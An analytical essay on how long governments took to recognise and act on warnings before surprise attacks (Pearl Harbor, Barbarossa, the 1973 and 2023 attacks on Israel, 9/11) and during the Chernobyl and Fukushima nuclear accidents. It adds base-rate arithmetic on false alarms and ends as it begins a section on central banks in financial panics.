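Kennedy's advisers had some control over how long they deliberated about the missiles in Cuba, but before a surprise attack, the attacker sets the deadline and the defenders don't know it. Official inquiries into such attacks usually try to establish when the first usable warning arrived, when it reached someone able to act, and when that person acted. Recognition time continues if a leader reads a warning but doesn't believe it, because the leader still doesn't know there is a crisis.

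### Pearl Harbor, 1941

Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii at 7:55 a.m. on Sunday, December 7, 1941, which was 1:25 p.m. in Washington. At 4:37 that morning, Washington time, the US Navy had intercepted an instruction to Japan's ambassador to deliver a long diplomatic message at exactly 1 p.m. Colonel Rufus Bratton of army intelligence had a translation by about 9 a.m. He suspected that the odd hour was timed to coincide with an attack somewhere and tried to reach General George Marshall, the head of the army, who was out riding.

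Marshall got to his office at about 11:25 and wrote a warning to the Pacific commanders. It left at about noon, or 6:30 a.m. in Honolulu, according to Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*. The army's radio link to Hawaii was not working, so the signal office used a commercial cable, according to *Alert Message Delayed*, a news report on a 1945 hearing. The cable company's Honolulu office received the warning 22 minutes before the attack, and a messenger set off with it by motorcycle. General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii, got the decoded text about seven hours after the first bombs fell.

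Marshall took about half an hour to decide, but most of the delay came before he saw the translation and after he handed over his reply. People in Hawaii also had warnings that morning. A destroyer reported at 6:53 a.m. that it had attacked a submarine near the harbour, and radar operators detected the approaching aircraft at 7:02. The officer who took the radar report assumed the aircraft were American bombers due that day.

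Washington had sent Hawaii a more general war warning on November 27. Marshall told Short to carry out reconnaissance, but Short thought the order was a mistake because the navy had taken over that job. He replied with plans to prevent sabotage. Apparently nobody in the War Department noticed that his reply left out reconnaissance, according to the Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995). The commanders in Hawaii thought an air raid was almost impossible while the fleet was there. In a February letter to Short, Marshall had listed a surprise air raid among the real dangers, yet he testified in 1944 that he had not expected an attack on Hawaii. The Army Pearl Harbor Board presented both statements together in the *Critical Period* chapter of its report.

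### Moscow in 1941 and Jerusalem in 1973

Soviet leaders had much longer. Germany invaded before dawn on June 22, 1941. In *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973), the historian Barton Whaley counted more than 80 earlier warnings. The American government passed one to the Soviet ambassador in March. Five days before the invasion, the head of Soviet state security sent Stalin a report from an agent in the German air force, who said preparations were complete. Stalin wrote an obscene reply across it, calling the agent a source of disinformation.

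On the evening of June 21, a German deserter told Soviet border troops that the attack would come at dawn. The defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, and the chief of staff, Georgy Zhukov, were in Stalin's office from 8:50 to 10:20 p.m. and left with an approved directive. Staff finished sending it to the border districts at about 12:30 a.m., three to four hours before the invasion. It ordered troops to man their fortifications and disperse their aircraft, but also told them not to respond to provocations. Many front-line units received it after the bombing had begun. The decision came 90 minutes after that last meeting began and more than three months after the American warning.

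Israel's leaders had about ten hours' warning before Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6, 1973. The night before, Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian official who spied for Israel, met the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, in London and told him that the two countries would attack the next day. The message reached Israel before 3 a.m. Prime Minister Golda Meir heard it at about 4 a.m., and the defence minister and the chief of staff soon afterwards.

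The chief of staff, David Elazar, wanted to call up most of the reserves and bomb Syria first. Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, opposed the bombing and thought a much smaller call-up would do. They argued before meeting Meir, and again in front of her from about 8 a.m. At about 9:20 she approved a large mobilisation but refused the air strike, partly because she would need American help and did not want Israel to look like the aggressor. Israel's war plans had assumed at least two days' notice of an attack. Marwan had said this one would begin at sunset, but it began just before 2 p.m., when most of the reservists were still on their way.

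After the war an official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, criticised the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, for refusing to switch on special listening equipment in Egypt because the Egyptians might discover it. Ilnai (2026), in *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7*, quotes the commission's view that sources lose all value if protecting them always takes priority over using them. Ilnai found no sign that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) had since written a doctrine on when to take that risk.

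### September 11, 2001

In the summer of 2001, American intelligence officers expected a large attack by al-Qaeda, though most thought it would come abroad. In June the armed forces moved ships out of port in Bahrain and the State Department tightened security at embassies. The 9/11 Commission found that President Bush's daily intelligence briefings had included more than 40 items related to Osama bin Laden between January 20 and September 10. One, on August 6, was about his wish to strike inside the United States. Officials did not know the date, targets or method, and domestic agencies had no plan to prevent such an attack.

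On the day of the attacks, officials had only minutes to act. A flight attendant on American Airlines Flight 11 telephoned the airline at 8:19 a.m. to report a hijacking. Air traffic controllers heard a hijacker's voice at 8:24, but the air defence centre for the north-eastern United States did not learn of the hijacking until 8:38. Its commander sought approval from his general, who told him to launch fighters and sort out the authority later. The order went out at 8:46, less than a minute before Flight 11 hit the World Trade Center.

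Those nine minutes were the most warning the air defenders had of any of the four hijackings. They learned of the second aircraft as it hit, and of the fourth after it had crashed. Vice President Cheney's authorisation to shoot down hijacked airliners reached them 28 minutes after that crash, at 10:31.

People outside the military chain of command acted sooner. At about 9:42, 56 minutes after the first impact, Ben Sliney, the operations manager at the civil aviation authority's command centre, ordered every aircraft over the United States to land. Passengers on United Airlines Flight 93, the fourth hijacked aircraft, learned by telephone what had happened in New York and attacked the hijackers 29 minutes after the hijacking began. They could act without the presidential permission that a military pilot would have needed to shoot down an airliner.

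### The night of October 6, 2023

Hamas invaded southern Israel from Gaza at 6:29 a.m. on October 7, 2023. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, had planted Israeli SIM cards in Gaza, and Hamas fighters activated 45 of them between the evening of October 5 and two hours before the attack, according to Michigan Public (2025). Shin Bet agents dismissed the activations as a warning sign because fighters had activated a similar number a year earlier.

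Major General Yaron Finkelman, the head of the IDF's Southern Command, heard about the cards at 9 p.m. on October 6, according to The Jerusalem Post. By midnight he and his intelligence chief were considering three explanations: a drill, a limited attack, or a raid by at most a few dozen fighters. They scheduled a full assessment for 10 a.m., but at 2:30 a.m. Finkelman moved it up to 3 a.m.

Ilnai reports that the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, first heard at 3:20 a.m. and spoke with Finkelman from 3:30 to about 4. The Jerusalem Post reports that Halevi's aide woke him between 2 and 3 a.m. and that the call started at 4. Although investigators have studied few nights so closely, the accounts still differ by up to 80 minutes on when the most senior officer knew.

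Halevi wrote on a sheet of paper, "Do not think this is nothing." He asked for another drone, a ground force at Zikim Beach, another at a tunnel in the south, and a strong posture at daybreak. But he and his staff also told officers to avoid visible movements, in case Hamas realised that Israel was watching the cards. Nobody sent troops to the tunnel. Finkelman found that a squad already went to the beach every morning and did not send another. Halevi also asked for an aircraft to move closer to Gaza, but the air force did not treat the request as urgent and moved the aircraft at about 8 a.m.

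Nobody woke the defence minister or the prime minister that night, so the political response time cannot be measured from any point before the attack. Finkelman recalled his brigade commanders but left the battalion commanders, who lead troops in the field, on holiday leave.

The IDF's inquiry into the night before Hamas's attack found at least five warning signs, each of which officers explained away. Investigators concluded that the IDF could have raised its readiness without exposing its sources, and that nobody had declared the situation urgent, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. Ynetnews also quotes an IDF finding that nobody had detected "any sign of this event in advance". That is consistent with the five warning signs only if "this event" means a mass invasion, which none of the officers imagined. In November 2025, a later IDF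 panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman concluded that the surprise did not come from a lack of information, as Lappin reported in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*. The IDF had not seriously considered a Hamas plan for such an invasion.

These are mostly an army's findings about itself, and they leave out what politicians knew. In September 2026 American newspapers and magazines reported that Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had warned Prime Minister Netanyahu in the weeks before the attack, though without details of its timing or scale, according to Ynetnews' *New Oct. 7 warning revealed* (2026). Netanyahu denies this, and his national security adviser at the time denies that one of the reported visits, by Egypt's intelligence chief, took place (i24NEWS, *Egypt's spy chief warned Israel of major Hamas attack*, 2026). Eichner and Tzimuki (2026), in a Hebrew timeline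 of the reported warnings, point out that foreign officials may leak such stories to clear their own governments of blame. Official minutes would be better evidence, but people can still dispute whether a recorded remark was a concrete warning.

A state commission could demand those minutes, but Israel still does not have one. Parliament gave a bill to create one preliminary approval on November 25, 2026, by 65 votes to 50, with three more readings to come (The Straits Times, *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry*, 2026).

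### The first hours of the invasion

The Israeli military recognised that something was wrong within minutes of the first rockets. The General Staff's command post was active at 6:31, two minutes after the attack began, and the Gaza Division declared its highest infiltration alert at 6:38, according to Ynetnews' *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave*. By 6:52 commanders had committed all the available reserve ground forces. They could do this quickly because the alert and its procedures already existed.

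However, the alert was based on the expectation that about 70 attackers would cross at four to eight points, and the first wave had 1,175. At 8:29 headquarters was receiving reports of only 55 per cent of the incidents under way, and by 10 a.m. still only 61 per cent. One officer told investigators that the IDF had no prepared air plan for even a tenth of what happened, so a hundred more fighter jets would not have helped.

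At about 7:58 commanders decided to seal the broken border from the air. The order came at 9:40, over three hours into the invasion. Finkelman later listed among his mistakes that he had not started a discussion about closing the border, which he thought had caused a delay of an hour and a half.

The first outside reinforcements reached some areas between 8:45 and 9:45, but they were too few to stop the advance until about 11 (The Jerusalem Post, *Timeline breaks down Hamas's October 7 invasion*). At Kibbutz Be'eri, 13 soldiers and 13 local defenders fought more than 300 attackers for the first seven hours (The Times of Israel, *For first 7 hours, residents fought terrorists almost alone*). At Kibbutz Nir Oz, the attackers had left by noon, before any reinforcements arrived. The army had at most five and a half hours to protect the people there, and did not reach them in time even though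 it was based in the same small country.

The table gives the time remaining before each attack. The row for 2001 covers only Flight 11.

| Attack | First usable warning | Warning reached someone able to act | Main action ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 1941 | 4½ hours | 2 hours | 1½ hours (warning arrived too late) |
| Soviet Union, 1941 | Over 3 months | Over 3 months | 3 to 4 hours |
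| Israel, 1973 | About 11 hours | 10 hours | 4½ hours |
| United States, 2001 | 28 minutes | 9 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| Israel, 2023 | 9½ hours | 3 hours | 2½ hours (few orders carried out) |

The third column depends on who counts as able to act. The 2023 entry is based on Halevi, but Finkelman, who had known since 9 p.m., could have raised the alert in the south on his own authority.

### Noise and disbelief

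Roberta Wohlstetter gave the best-known explanation of these delays in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She argued that American officials had plenty of accurate signals but could not pick them out from "noise", the much larger mass of irrelevant or misleading information. When officials learned of the 1 p.m. deadline, which looks decisive now, they also had signs of Japanese moves against South-East Asia, and possibly against the Soviet Union.

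If she is right, collecting more information may make matters worse. *Crisis Warning* (Phillips and Rimkunas, 1978), a study for the US Defense Department, quotes a general who complained that the armed forces were gathering data faster than they could transmit or use it. But restricting information causes problems too. Officials did not send the decoded Japanese diplomatic messages themselves to the navy's intelligence unit at Pearl Harbor, according to *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, part of a 1945 inquiry. On October 7 the IDF shared only fragments of information with many officers, and its investigators thought that a single authority with all the information would probably have raised the alert.

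Richard Betts, in *Surprise Attack* (1982), put more weight on what leaders do after a warning. They may doubt it, ask for confirmation, or hold back because mobilising could provoke the war they hope to avoid. Stalin's case fits this account far better than Wohlstetter's, since he received repeated warnings and rejected them. Whaley added that German deception had given Stalin a clear but false expectation that Hitler would make demands before attacking.

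The times in the table support different explanations in different cases. At Pearl Harbor, most of the delay came from getting the message to Marshall and then to Short. In 1973, Meir and her ministers had a clear warning and spent over five hours deciding how far to trust it and what to do. Halevi's case falls between these, because he heard the warning and took it more seriously than his staff did, but prepared for the wrong attack.

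### Why most warnings are false

Delay can also be a sensible reaction to a warning. Suppose that an attack comes on one night in 5,000, or about once in 14 years. A certain warning sign appears on 90 per cent of the nights before an attack, but also on 2 per cent of ordinary nights, about seven a year. Over 5,000 nights, the sign will appear on about 100 ordinary nights and, most likely, once before the attack. So the chance of an attack when it appears is:

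0.9 / (0.9 + 0.02 × 4,999) ≈ 0.9 per cent

More than 99 of every 100 warnings are false, even though the warning sign appears before almost every attack. A government that calls up its reserves at every warning, at 100 million dollars each time, will spend about 10 billion dollars to be ready for one real attack. It will also frighten its neighbours and teach its officers to ignore alarms.

A second sign that is as reliable as the first and independent of it would raise the chance of an attack to about 29 per cent, which is a reason to wait for one. But the officers who judged the signs on October 6 did not weigh them independently, because they explained them all away with the same assumption, that Hamas did not want a war. Waiting also uses up time that the response may need. A government that needs two days to mobilise will be too late if it is sure only ten hours before the attack.

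The arithmetic is a much weaker reason to delay precautions that are easy to take. With a 0.9 per cent chance of attack, a step is worth taking if the harm it would prevent is more than about 112 times the burden it imposes. Recalling battalion commanders or telephoning a minister easily meets that threshold. The SIM cards were a difficult case because visible precautions could have led Israel to lose the source, and with it the next warning.

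The result also depends heavily on how often the sign appears on ordinary nights. If it appeared on only one ordinary night a year, about 6 per cent of warnings would be real. So if there were few other precedents, the Shin Bet's precedent from a year earlier was weak grounds for dismissing the cards. The Jerusalem Post reports that intelligence officials told commanders it had happened many times, which would make their calm more reasonable. Officials would have no such history for a tip about an opening between rival AI systems, so they could hardly estimate how often such tips were false.

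### Ukraine, 2021–22

American officials briefed President Biden in October 2021 on intelligence that Russia was planning a large invasion of Ukraine. Russia invaded on February 24, 2022, so the United States had more than four months to respond and persuade others. It sent the CIA director to Moscow in early November, shared intelligence with its allies and later published much of it.

Governments still reached different conclusions. Britain began flying anti-tank weapons to Ukraine in January. French and German officials could see the Russian troops but doubted that President Putin would order a full invasion. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, said afterwards that French analysts had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much. They were largely right about the cost, but it did not deter Putin. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in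 Kyiv when the invasion began. Germany agreed to send weapons two days later.

President Zelensky complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging Ukraine's economy. Ukraine declared a state of emergency the day before the invasion and ordered general mobilisation after it began, although its forces had moved some aircraft and air defences out of danger before the attack.

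Past errors probably contributed to these differences, because many Europeans remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Lack of time cannot explain the differences, and neither can secrecy, since the main claims were in newspapers by December. More warning gave governments that already believed the Americans time to act, but did much less to convince the others.

### The warnings that people heeded

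Investigators rarely examine attacks that did not happen. The Joint Congressional Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack heard 43 witnesses, after seven earlier inquiries into the same attack. In the invented example above, an inquiry would ask why officers ignored the warning sign on the night of the attack, but it would probably not study the 100 nights on which ignoring the same sign was correct. Knowing the outcome also distorts judgement. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical event had ended rated that ending as more predictable than did people who did not know.

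Some successful responses to warnings are well documented. In May 1942 US Navy codebreakers in Hawaii worked out that Japan's next target was Midway Atoll. They confirmed it by having Midway report a false water shortage, which Japanese messages then mentioned. Admiral Chester Nimitz reinforced the atoll and had his carriers waiting when the Japanese fleet attacked on June 4. He had about two weeks, a specific target and an approximate date, much more than Short or Halevi had. The political scientist Erik Dahl compared failures with successes in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) and concluded that success usually depended on precise warnings and leaders willing to listen.

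Ilnai describes a smaller case. Not long before October 7, Israeli military intelligence received a vague report that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, was about to assassinate the former defence minister Moshe Ya'alon. Shin Bet guards went to Ya'alon's home and told him to stay inside. Early in the morning, a bomb exploded on his usual cycling route. Halevi's staff had let Halevi sleep because the report was so vague, and he told them they should have woken him. Ilnai says this is why they called him on October 7.

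Another successful response may have deprived Israel of later warnings. Israel learned that Hezbollah planned to fire missiles at a patrol boat near the Lebanese border, and the navy withdrew the boat at once. Hezbollah noticed and reacted, and experiences like this made Halevi more protective of sources. A record of the incident would show the very short response time but not the possible loss of later warnings.

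Sometimes nobody can tell whether a response succeeded. In the spring of 1973, after reports that Egypt would attack in May, Elazar put Israeli forces on a costly alert, and no attack came. Zeira, who had called war unlikely, gained credibility that he still had in October. If the alert made President Sadat of Egypt postpone his plans, it succeeded, but Israeli officials remembered it as a false alarm.

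## Official delays at Chernobyl and Fukushima

National leaders spent the most important hours of the accidents at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 without an accurate account of what had happened, even though the operators worked within a few hundred metres of the reactors. Nobody was trying to deceive those operators, as an enemy would before a surprise attack.

### Chernobyl, April 26–28, 1986

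At 1:23 a.m. on April 26, 1986, operators at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine pressed the emergency shutdown button during a safety test. Seconds later, an explosion destroyed the fourth reactor. The shutdown helped cause the explosion, because the control rods had graphite sections that briefly raised the reactor's power as they went in. Soviet engineers had seen this effect in 1983 at a similar plant in Lithuania and had not fixed it. They had more than two years to prevent the accident, but by the time anyone in the control room knew of a danger, it was too late. Soviet officials at first blamed mainly the operators. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) revised its 1986 report on the accident in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), using information that had come out since.

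Anatoly Dyatlov, the engineer in charge of the test, thought that a tank had exploded and the reactor was intact. His staff spent hours trying to pump water into a core that had been destroyed. Most of the plant's working radiation meters could show no more than 3.6 roentgen an hour. The readings went off the scale, and managers reported the maximum as the actual level. The plant's civil defence chief had a stronger meter and measured about 200, but the director, Viktor Bryukhanov, refused to believe him.

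Bryukhanov telephoned Moscow at about 3 a.m. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, later recalled being called at about 5. That day a deputy energy minister wrote to the party's Central Committee that the health ministry saw no need to evacuate the nearby city of Pripyat. A government commission under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister, reached Pripyat at about 8 p.m., nearly 19 hours after the explosion. Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov told colleagues two days later that Saturday's information had been "more or less calm" until Shcherbina and the energy minister flew there and found a worse situation, according to the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo*.

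The commission then argued about evacuation. Civil defence officials wanted to move people quickly. Health officials cited Soviet rules that required evacuation only above an expected dose of 75 rem, which the city had not yet reached. Participants recall different times for the decision, from late Saturday evening to Sunday morning. About 1,200 buses had come from Kyiv, and from 2 p.m. on Sunday they emptied most of the city in about three hours.

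The Politburo, the party's highest body, discussed the accident on April 28. According to the National Security Archive's record, Vladimir Dolgikh, who briefed the meeting, reported a radiation level of 1,000 roentgen near the reactor, about 280 times the reading that managers had first passed on. But he also said, wrongly, that the operators had followed regulations. The head of the KGB, the security police, said the population was calm and that only a small circle knew of the accident. Gorbachev wanted a public statement without delay. *Chernobyl's Dirty Secrets* (Yaroshinskaya, 2011) dates the first discussion a day later, to April 29, perhaps because it counts only regular sessions.

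On the Monday morning after the Chernobyl explosion, workers' contaminated shoes set off radiation alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 km away. Swedish diplomats asked Moscow for an explanation and got none. At about 9 p.m., nearly 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences.

The Politburo record does not mention Sweden, though people often say that Sweden forced the announcement. Anatoly Dobrynin, by then a party secretary, did argue that the Americans would notice the radioactive cloud anyway, so the leaders at least expected foreigners to find out. Unlike Kennedy's secrecy in 1962, which gave him time to think, Soviet secrecy mostly meant that people in Pripyat spent Saturday outdoors. Even after the announcement, the Politburo approved separate texts for newspapers, capitalist governments and socialist governments, according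 to a protocol published by the National Security Archive.

### Fukushima, from the earthquake to the evacuation orders

An earthquake struck north-eastern Japan at 2:46 p.m. on Friday, March 11, 2011. The three running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, but their fuel still needed cooling. The tsunami peaked at 3:37 p.m. and flooded the emergency generators, according to the parliamentary inquiry's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012). The plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), sent its first formal notice at 3:42 p.m. The law counted a power failure only once it had lasted five minutes, so TEPCO could hardly have sent the notice sooner.

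The emergency declaration took longer. The final report of the government's inquiry, the Cabinet Secretariat's *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, sets out the steps. At 4:45 TEPCO told the nuclear regulator, NISA, that it might be unable to inject water into Units 1 and 2. It temporarily withdrew the warning when a water reading came back, then restored it at 5:07, according to a list TEPCO compiled later. NISA checked TEPCO's report and got the industry minister's approval at 5:35.

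The minister took it to Prime Minister Naoto Kan, who asked whether the reactors might explode or melt down and what the law said. Officials could not answer many of his questions and had not brought the relevant laws. Kan broke off for a five-minute meeting with party leaders, approved the declaration by 6:30, and the government issued it at 7:03, 2 hours and 18 minutes after TEPCO's warning. NISA and the minister had taken 50 minutes of that time, Kan up to 55, and the officials issuing the declaration at least 33.

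According to TEPCO's later computer analysis, the fuel in Unit 1 began to emerge from the water at about 6:10 and core damage began at about 6:50, so the core was already failing when Kan's government declared the emergency. A prompt declaration would probably not have saved it, because a declaration didn't supply power or water. The National Diet of Japan's commission concluded that training and preparation were so poor that nobody could have changed the course of events once the plant had lost all power. The government's inquiry thought that venting and adding water earlier might have reduced the damage and the release of radiation. The two views are compatible if better-prepared workers could have taken those steps earlier.

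Evacuation orders came faster where officials could borrow a figure from a drill:

| Time | Order |
|---|---|
| March 11, 8:50 p.m. | Fukushima's governor tells people within 2 km to leave |
| March 11, 9:23 p.m. | The government extends this to 3 km and tells people within 10 km to stay indoors |
| March 12, 5:44 a.m. | The government evacuates everyone within 10 km |
| March 12, 6:25 p.m. | The government evacuates everyone within 20 km, after an explosion at Unit 1 |

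The governor's order had no specific legal basis, but the prefecture had practised a 2 km evacuation. Kan's advisers based the 3 km figure on IAEA guidance and earlier exercises. Under the official plan, a local centre 5 km from the plant should have drawn up the orders. Damage prevented many of its staff from getting there, the earthquake had cut its communications, and it had no filters to keep out radioactive material. Nobody in Tokyo completed the paperwork giving the centre authority, and its staff eventually decided to assume that it had been completed.

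Only about 20 per cent of people in the town hosting the plant knew of the accident when the 3 km evacuation order came, according to the National Diet of Japan. Most people within 10 km learned of the accident from the order the next morning. Phone calls got through so slowly that most local governments heard of the orders from television and other media, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's interim inquiry report. Still, at 12:30 a.m., 15 hours before the first explosion, officials confirmed that the 3 km zone was empty.

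### Venting Unit 1

Venting lets steam out of the containment, the steel vessel around a reactor, before the pressure can break it, but it also spreads some radioactive material. The plant's managers ordered preparations at about midnight on March 11, and workers began venting Unit 1 at about 2 p.m. the next day, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries*. The Ministry of the Environment puts the start at 2:30 p.m. A hydrogen explosion blew the top off the building at 3:36 p.m.

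Part of the delay came before midnight, when managers believed that Unit 1's isolation condenser, a cooling device, was working. It had largely stopped when the power failed. The water level began to drop at about 4:42 p.m., and by 5:50 radiation near the building was too high for workers to go in and check. At 6:18 the operators began to suspect the condenser. They told the plant's emergency centre, but so vaguely that managers thought cooling was continuing. Nobody on duty had years of experience with the device.

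Implementation took most of the remaining 14 hours. Without electricity, workers could not open the valves remotely, and they searched by torchlight through manuals with missing diagrams. They also waited for nearby residents to leave. The first team went in soon after 9 a.m. and partly opened one valve. The second turned back because of the radiation, so workers had to find a portable compressor and force another valve open from outside.

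In Tokyo, ministers suspected TEPCO of stalling. The industry minister formally ordered the venting at 6:50 a.m., and Kan flew to the plant, arriving at 7:11. The parliamentary commission criticised the visit for taking up managers' time and confusing the chain of command. But most of the delay came from the radiation and the loss of power, which neither the order nor the visit could fix.

At Unit 3 the gap in water injection was shorter but easier to avoid. Operators switched off a failing pump at 2:42 a.m. on March 13 without another source of water ready, and told senior managers only afterwards. Fire engines had been available since the previous morning but did not begin pumping until about 9:25 a.m. The inquiry thought workers could have prepared them before the pump stopped.

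### The unused radiation forecasts

Japan had a computer system, SPEEDI, for predicting where radioactive material would travel. In drills, officials used it to choose evacuation zones. It needed data on how much the reactors were releasing, but the data links from the plant had failed, so technicians assumed a release of one becquerel an hour, a tiny arbitrary amount. From 4:49 p.m. on March 11, this gave them hourly forecasts of the plume's direction, but not of the dose.

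Government agencies also ran 84 forecasts that assumed other releases in the first few days. NISA sent one to the prime minister's office in the early hours of March 12, with a note that it was unreliable, and Cabinet officials did not report it to Kan. On March 15, senior education ministry figures saw a forecast of high radiation over north-eastern Japan, and some feared publishing it would cause unnecessary confusion. The next day the ministry told the Nuclear Safety Commission, an advisory body, to take over the system. The commission understood this to mean only running the calculations. It first published an estimate on the evening of March 23, and the government did not release all the forecasts until early May.

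Meanwhile, some families had moved into more contaminated areas. The government inquiry thought that the simple forecasts could have helped them choose which way to go. The parliamentary commission considered SPEEDI too unreliable to set evacuation zones without real data from the reactors. A presentation published by NERIS (2012), a European network on nuclear emergencies, similarly argues that urgent evacuations should be based on the state of the plant, as the first Japanese orders were. *Insights Concerning the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident Vol. 1* supports a more limited use of the forecasts, to guide where monitoring teams should go.

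I think the inquiry was right about the simple forecasts. Officials did not need a dose estimate to warn people against travelling downwind. But they had practised only with complete data, and they seem not to have considered that a partial answer could be useful.

### Bad news on its way up a hierarchy

At both plants, someone close to the reactor had better information than the people in charge. At Chernobyl, Bryukhanov rejected a reading that implied a catastrophe, and he had reason to fear blame for one. At Fukushima, managers seem to have made an honest mistake about the condenser. But TEPCO told the press at 7:35 p.m. that it was successfully cooling Units 1 to 3, after warning the government that it could not confirm this. TEPCO later listed the press statement as false.

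False reassurance can delay a response more than silence does. During the Fukushima accident, Kan was getting almost no information, so he telephoned the plant and then flew there. After the Chernobyl explosion, Soviet leaders received reassuring reports on Saturday, which gave them less reason to press for more information.

Distortion can build up even if each person is fairly reliable. Suppose a warning has to pass through five people, from a technician to a minister, and each has an 80 per cent chance of passing it on without softening it. The chance that it arrives intact is:

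0.8<sup>5</sup> ≈ 33 per cent

If the minister also has a direct link to the plant that gives a 50 per cent chance of hearing the same warning, the chance of the warning arriving by at least one route doubles to about 66 per cent. This assumes the two routes fail independently, but they would fail together if the technician were wrong.

TEPCO's head office had a video link that let it see and hear the plant, but hardly anyone at the regulator's emergency centre knew this, and nobody thought of installing a screen there. On March 15, more than three days into the accident, the government and TEPCO set up a joint headquarters in TEPCO's building, which gave officials the same information as the company. Officials had needed little more than permission to enter a room.

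Direct links also let leaders interfere. On the evening of March 12, a TEPCO executive at the prime minister's office told the plant's head, Masao Yoshida, to stop pumping seawater into Unit 1 because Kan had not yet approved it. Yoshida quietly told a colleague to keep pumping, then loudly ordered a halt so that head office would think he had complied. As with MacArthur in Korea, his disobedience saved time. Following the order would have done harm, and deceiving head office allowed the pumping to continue.

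### Whether openness made Japan faster

The table counts from the explosion at Chernobyl and from the peak of the tsunami at Fukushima.

| Stage | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| National leader hears of the accident | About 3½ hours | Under 1½ hours |
| A senior official with authority learns how serious it is | About 19 hours | 2 hours |
| Officials order the first evacuation | 21 to 33 hours | 5¼ hours |
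| Nearest residents are out | About 39 hours | 9 hours |
| Government tells the public | 68 hours | 4 hours |

For the second row, I used Shcherbina's arrival at Chernobyl and the industry minister's approval at Fukushima. Japan emptied the nearest zone 30 hours sooner than the Soviet Union did, and by this measure faster recognition accounts for 17 of those hours.

Japan's faster response is only weak evidence that open societies respond faster, because the two accidents were 25 years apart and differed in other ways. Japan had a nuclear emergency law, passed after an accident in 1999, and could learn from Chernobyl. The Fukushima reactors also failed gradually, with several hours between the loss of power and the first large releases. Soviet officials had to move about 45,000 people from Pripyat, far more than lived within 3 km of Fukushima Daiichi, and they did so quickly once they gave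 the order.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, reporters had the story within hours, but the governor took about 56 hours to advise pregnant women and small children to leave the area. Soviet officials evacuated Pripyat sooner than that. Waiting was defensible because the plant had released little radiation, and the governor's advice followed a misunderstanding about a radiation reading. The plant's operators had also misread their instruments and left a valve open for more than two hours.

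Openness has a clearer effect on how soon the public learns of an accident. Japan announced its emergency within hours, and television then reached the local governments that officials could not reach by telephone. In Pripyat, the authorities restricted telephone calls, so residents had no such substitute for official warnings. But even with Japan's free press, Kan did not know that the condenser had stopped, and the radiation forecasts were not published for 12 days.

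### Notification rules and later tests

The Soviet silence led governments to write a treaty unusually fast. They adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on September 26, 1986, five months after the explosion, and it came into force on October 27. If an accident could send radioactive material across a border in amounts that matter for safety, a country must notify the countries that may be affected, either directly or through the IAEA. It must notify them "forthwith" and then supply details "promptly". The convention sets no deadline in hours, so a government that is still deciding whether an accident is serious has not clearly broken it.

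A release in 2017 showed how weak the duty to notify can be. Instruments across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that autumn, and scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia denied that its plant was responsible, and no country gave notice of an accident, so the case would be censored in a dataset of notification times. However, the levels outside Russia were harmless, so a government could argue that the convention did not apply.

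National rules are often more exact. TEPCO's plan in 2011 gave the head of the plant 15 minutes to send the first notice, according to the Cabinet Secretariat. American plants have 15 minutes to classify an emergency and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. Regulators score the plants on accuracy and speed, mostly in drills, and nearly all have stayed above the 90 per cent standard. Those results show that trained staff can make a familiar classification quickly when their instruments work. They are weaker evidence of how staff would perform in an accident like the one Bryukhanov faced at Chernobyl.

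Japan replaced its regulator in September 2012 with a body separate from the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Under the new rules, people within about 5 km of a plant evacuate when conditions at the plant pass set limits, before any release of radiation is measured. In 2014 the regulator stopped using SPEEDI for evacuation decisions. Officials thus decided in advance two questions that Kan's advisers had argued over during the night.

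An earthquake on the Noto Peninsula on January 1, 2024, partly tested these arrangements. The reactors at the nearby Shika plant had been shut down since 2011 and released nothing dangerous. Up to 18 of the 116 radiation monitors around the plant stopped sending data, compared with 23 of Fukushima prefecture's 24 during the accident there. But landslides blocked evacuation roads, and many of the houses where people would have sheltered had collapsed. The plant's operator first reported no significant change in sea level, but later reported a tsunami of about 3 metres.

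## Central banks and finance ministries in financial panics

Central banks may be the fastest large public institutions. They can watch market prices change by the second, whereas officials in Tokyo had little idea what was happening inside the reactors at Fukushima. Lawmakers have usually given them emergency powers in advance, so they can lend without waiting for a new law. Few people have to agree, since the board of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, has only seven seats. And because central banks create the money they lend, investors tend to believe their promises and act on them at once.

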